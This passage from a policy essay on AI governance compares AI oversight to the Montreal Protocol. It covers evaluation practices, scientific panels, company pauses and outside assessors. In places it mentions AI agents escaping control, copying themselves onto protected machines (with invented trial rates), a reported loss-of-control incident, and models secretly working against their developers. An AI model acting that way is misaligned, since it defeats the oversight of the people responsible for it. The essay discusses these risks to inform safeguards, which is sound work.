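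An organization that sets its own stopping rule may later change it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, and the tests that would give warning of it, before training a model that needed the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released such a model in May 2025 without setting out those tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one included capability thresholds for the fourth level.

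Some rule changes are reasonable, as when NIH relaxed its early rules on genetic engineering. But an AI developer shouldn't be able to relax a rule at the moment it applies. An outside authority could approve changes and apply them only to later models.

### A baseline for society

Long-term atmospheric records have helped protect the ozone layer more than once. British measurements at Halley Bay revealed the ozone hole in 1985. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that CFC-11 in the air was declining more slowly than expected under a worldwide ban. Other scientists traced much of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

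An AI equivalent would track measures such as labour's share of income, which Kulveit and colleagues have suggested, or the share of official decisions that people make. Statistical agencies already collect some of this data, but there is no agreement on which changes should prompt action.

A slow change takes a long time to confirm. Suppose labour's share of income typically varies by one percentage point around its trend. It would take about nine years to distinguish a steady fall of 0.3 points a year from this variation, and about 17 years for a fall of 0.1 points a year. In practice, detection could take longer because high and low years tend to cluster.

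Even then, economists could blame trade, ageing or changes in the law instead of AI. Comparing industries or countries that adopt AI at different times could partly address this, but that becomes harder as adoption spreads. According to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), more than a billion people already use conversational AI every week. Each year that passes without measurements, researchers lose part of the record of what society was like before AI.

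### Scientific panels

Governments designed the Montreal Protocol to be changed, and from 1990 they had to review its controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. One panel studies the atmosphere, another how ozone loss affects health and ecosystems, and a third whether substitutes work and what they cost. Before the panels existed, government agencies on both sides of the Atlantic had published separate reports with conflicting conclusions. Robert Watson of NASA did much to bring this work together in a single assessment.

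The panels advise the governments, which make the decisions. If a substance is already on the treaty's list, governments can bring its deadline forward through an "adjustment". They try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries. The change then binds every member without a new ratification. Adding a substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

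In 1987 developed countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. Developing countries received extra time and money. Governments could therefore start with a limit that was too weak and tighten it as evidence and substitutes arrived.

AI has two international scientific reviews. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and its second edition appeared in February 2026.

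| | Montreal Protocol panels | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | ozone, its effects and substitutes | opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | capabilities, risks and safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| Experts | hundreds, including some from industry | 40, serving three-year terms | about 100, with advisers nominated by governments |
| Access to data | atmospheric measurements and the production figures that countries must report | mainly published research; no power to demand company data | mainly published research; no power to demand company data |
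| Link to binding decisions | governments can tighten binding limits | reports to a UN dialogue that sets no binding limits | none |

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the UN panel's report of 1 July 2026, which covers seven subject areas, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence on AI is clear. Yet its co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters it had included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That makes the report more credible but also more likely to miss a risk. In 1984, the idea that reactions on cloud particles could destroy ozone would hardly have met this standard.

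The UN panel can also work faster than its annual reporting schedule. It published a brief on the Hugging Face attack ten weeks after the break-in ended. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), names three conditions that were all present: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. It doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring. A full report is due in 2027.

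Both reviews lack data. Atmospheric scientists could sample the air without DuPont's permission, but companies hold most of the evidence about AI agents. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows one way to get better data. Participating companies let METR test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a company is about to release a model. But the companies decided which of their private information METR could publish.

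The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on CFCs, but binding controls followed two years later. This partly answers the fair criticism that a panel with no treaty behind it changes little. Governments may be less willing to adopt binding controls on AI. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Yoshua Bengio chairs one of the two reviews and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them would not be fully independent confirmation.

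### An open-weight agent, worked through

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of an agent that can do office work on a computer for hours without help. Its 40 billion weights take up 20 gigabytes at four bits each, so they fit on the graphics card of a powerful home computer. The company expects two million downloads in a year.

The model looks fairly safe in ordinary tests. It is less capable than the best closed models, and it never copies itself onto a protected machine in 50 trials. But with 95% confidence, the true success rate could still be as high as 6%. Testers then spend $20,000 retraining it to hack, and it succeeds in 4 of 50 trials, or 8%. (These figures are all invented.)

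| Practice | What it would flag | Decision it would inform | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before training | a plan to publish a model that nobody can yet test | which data to leave out, and whether to promise publication | which abilities will appear |
| Spread trigger | two million copies that nobody can recall | whether to require a full review despite low scores | whether the model does any harm |
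| Worst-case experiment | 8% success after retraining | whether to publish this version | what people with more money or better tools could do |
| Staged release | four serious incidents in 30,000 sessions on the company's own computers | whether to go on to publication | how people would use it unobserved |
| Baseline monitoring | nothing before release, perhaps a fall in office jobs years later | how to treat later models | how much of the fall this model caused |
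| Scientific panel | how much the model adds to what other open models can do | whether governments need a common rule | how much added risk people should accept |

An assessor who looked only at the ordinary tests would probably approve publishing the weights. The spread trigger would lead to the retraining experiment, which gives a reason to wait. Meanwhile, the company could offer the model through its own interface. If it had agreed beforehand to stop after more than one serious incident in 30,000 sessions, the four incidents would rule out publication for now. Waiting would keep both choices open, because the company could publish the weights later but could never take them back.

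A company has less reason to delay release if a rival has already published a model that succeeds in 7% of the same trials, because attackers would gain little from another. But if every company reasons this way, the danger grows a little with each release. If 2 million people downloaded the model and one in 100,000 tried to misuse it, that would be 20 people, but nobody knows the real share.

### What companies and governments have accepted so far

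All six practices face the objection that a company or country that adopts them alone will fall behind. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

Companies have since slowed down anyway, but only briefly. OpenAI paused training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days. It moved resources to safety during the first pause, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. On 12 September the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks lasts until January. UA.News reports that smaller research projects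 continued and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security was not good enough by then.

These pauses set the companies back fairly little. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, a company that made no progress for six weeks would fall behind by about a third of a doubling. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. The pauses show that short delays are possible despite competition, but not that a company would accept a long one.

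Competition between countries may also be less of an obstacle to testing before release than many people assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without learning from American progress. If American companies held back new models for testing, Chinese companies would also have to wait to learn from them, so the gap might not shrink. Limits on computing power, however, would reduce the American lead. These estimates are uncertain, and the argument applies only while American companies are ahead.

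Assessment may also be too slow. Apollo plans to spend four months inside OpenAI, and in that time the length of the tasks that the best agents can complete may double. One remedy is to assess monitoring and security, which may change less than the models do. Another is a gate before training, which would delay the next training run until the assessment is finished.

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR would have access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers and office space, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risk but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge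 in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing biological and chemical risks, has less access and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and that METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests during a six-week pilot. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

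Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says their access falls short of that promise. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. The criticism about independence seems right, but the assessors will still have access to unreleased models and training data that outsiders rarely see. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, so a conflict of interest remains.

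The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits six companies to something similar. The one-page accord, signed on 29 September, calls for internal controls during training and deployment, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

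In December the companies agreed with the White House to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also aim to have the board committees meet by the January date. The accord's four layers cover part of a gate before training, but not recalling published weights or measuring slow changes in society.

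A limit is also hard to enforce when nobody agrees on how to measure the harm. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments weight each gas by how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of halon-1301, a firefighting gas, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. AI has no such unit, but regulators could still set narrower limits, such as on how often agents escape during tests or how long staff take to shut them down. Those limits would help with escaping agents, but not with a gradual loss of human influence.

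The six practices also differ in how much benefit they delay. Monitoring society and running scientific panels don't delay any product, and most worst-case experiments take weeks. A rule against publishing model weights would withhold more benefit, especially from researchers and poorer countries. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the UN panel's concern that many developing countries depend on AI they can't inspect or adapt. Open models are one of the few ways they could do both, which is a good reason to review these models quickly and publish those that pass.
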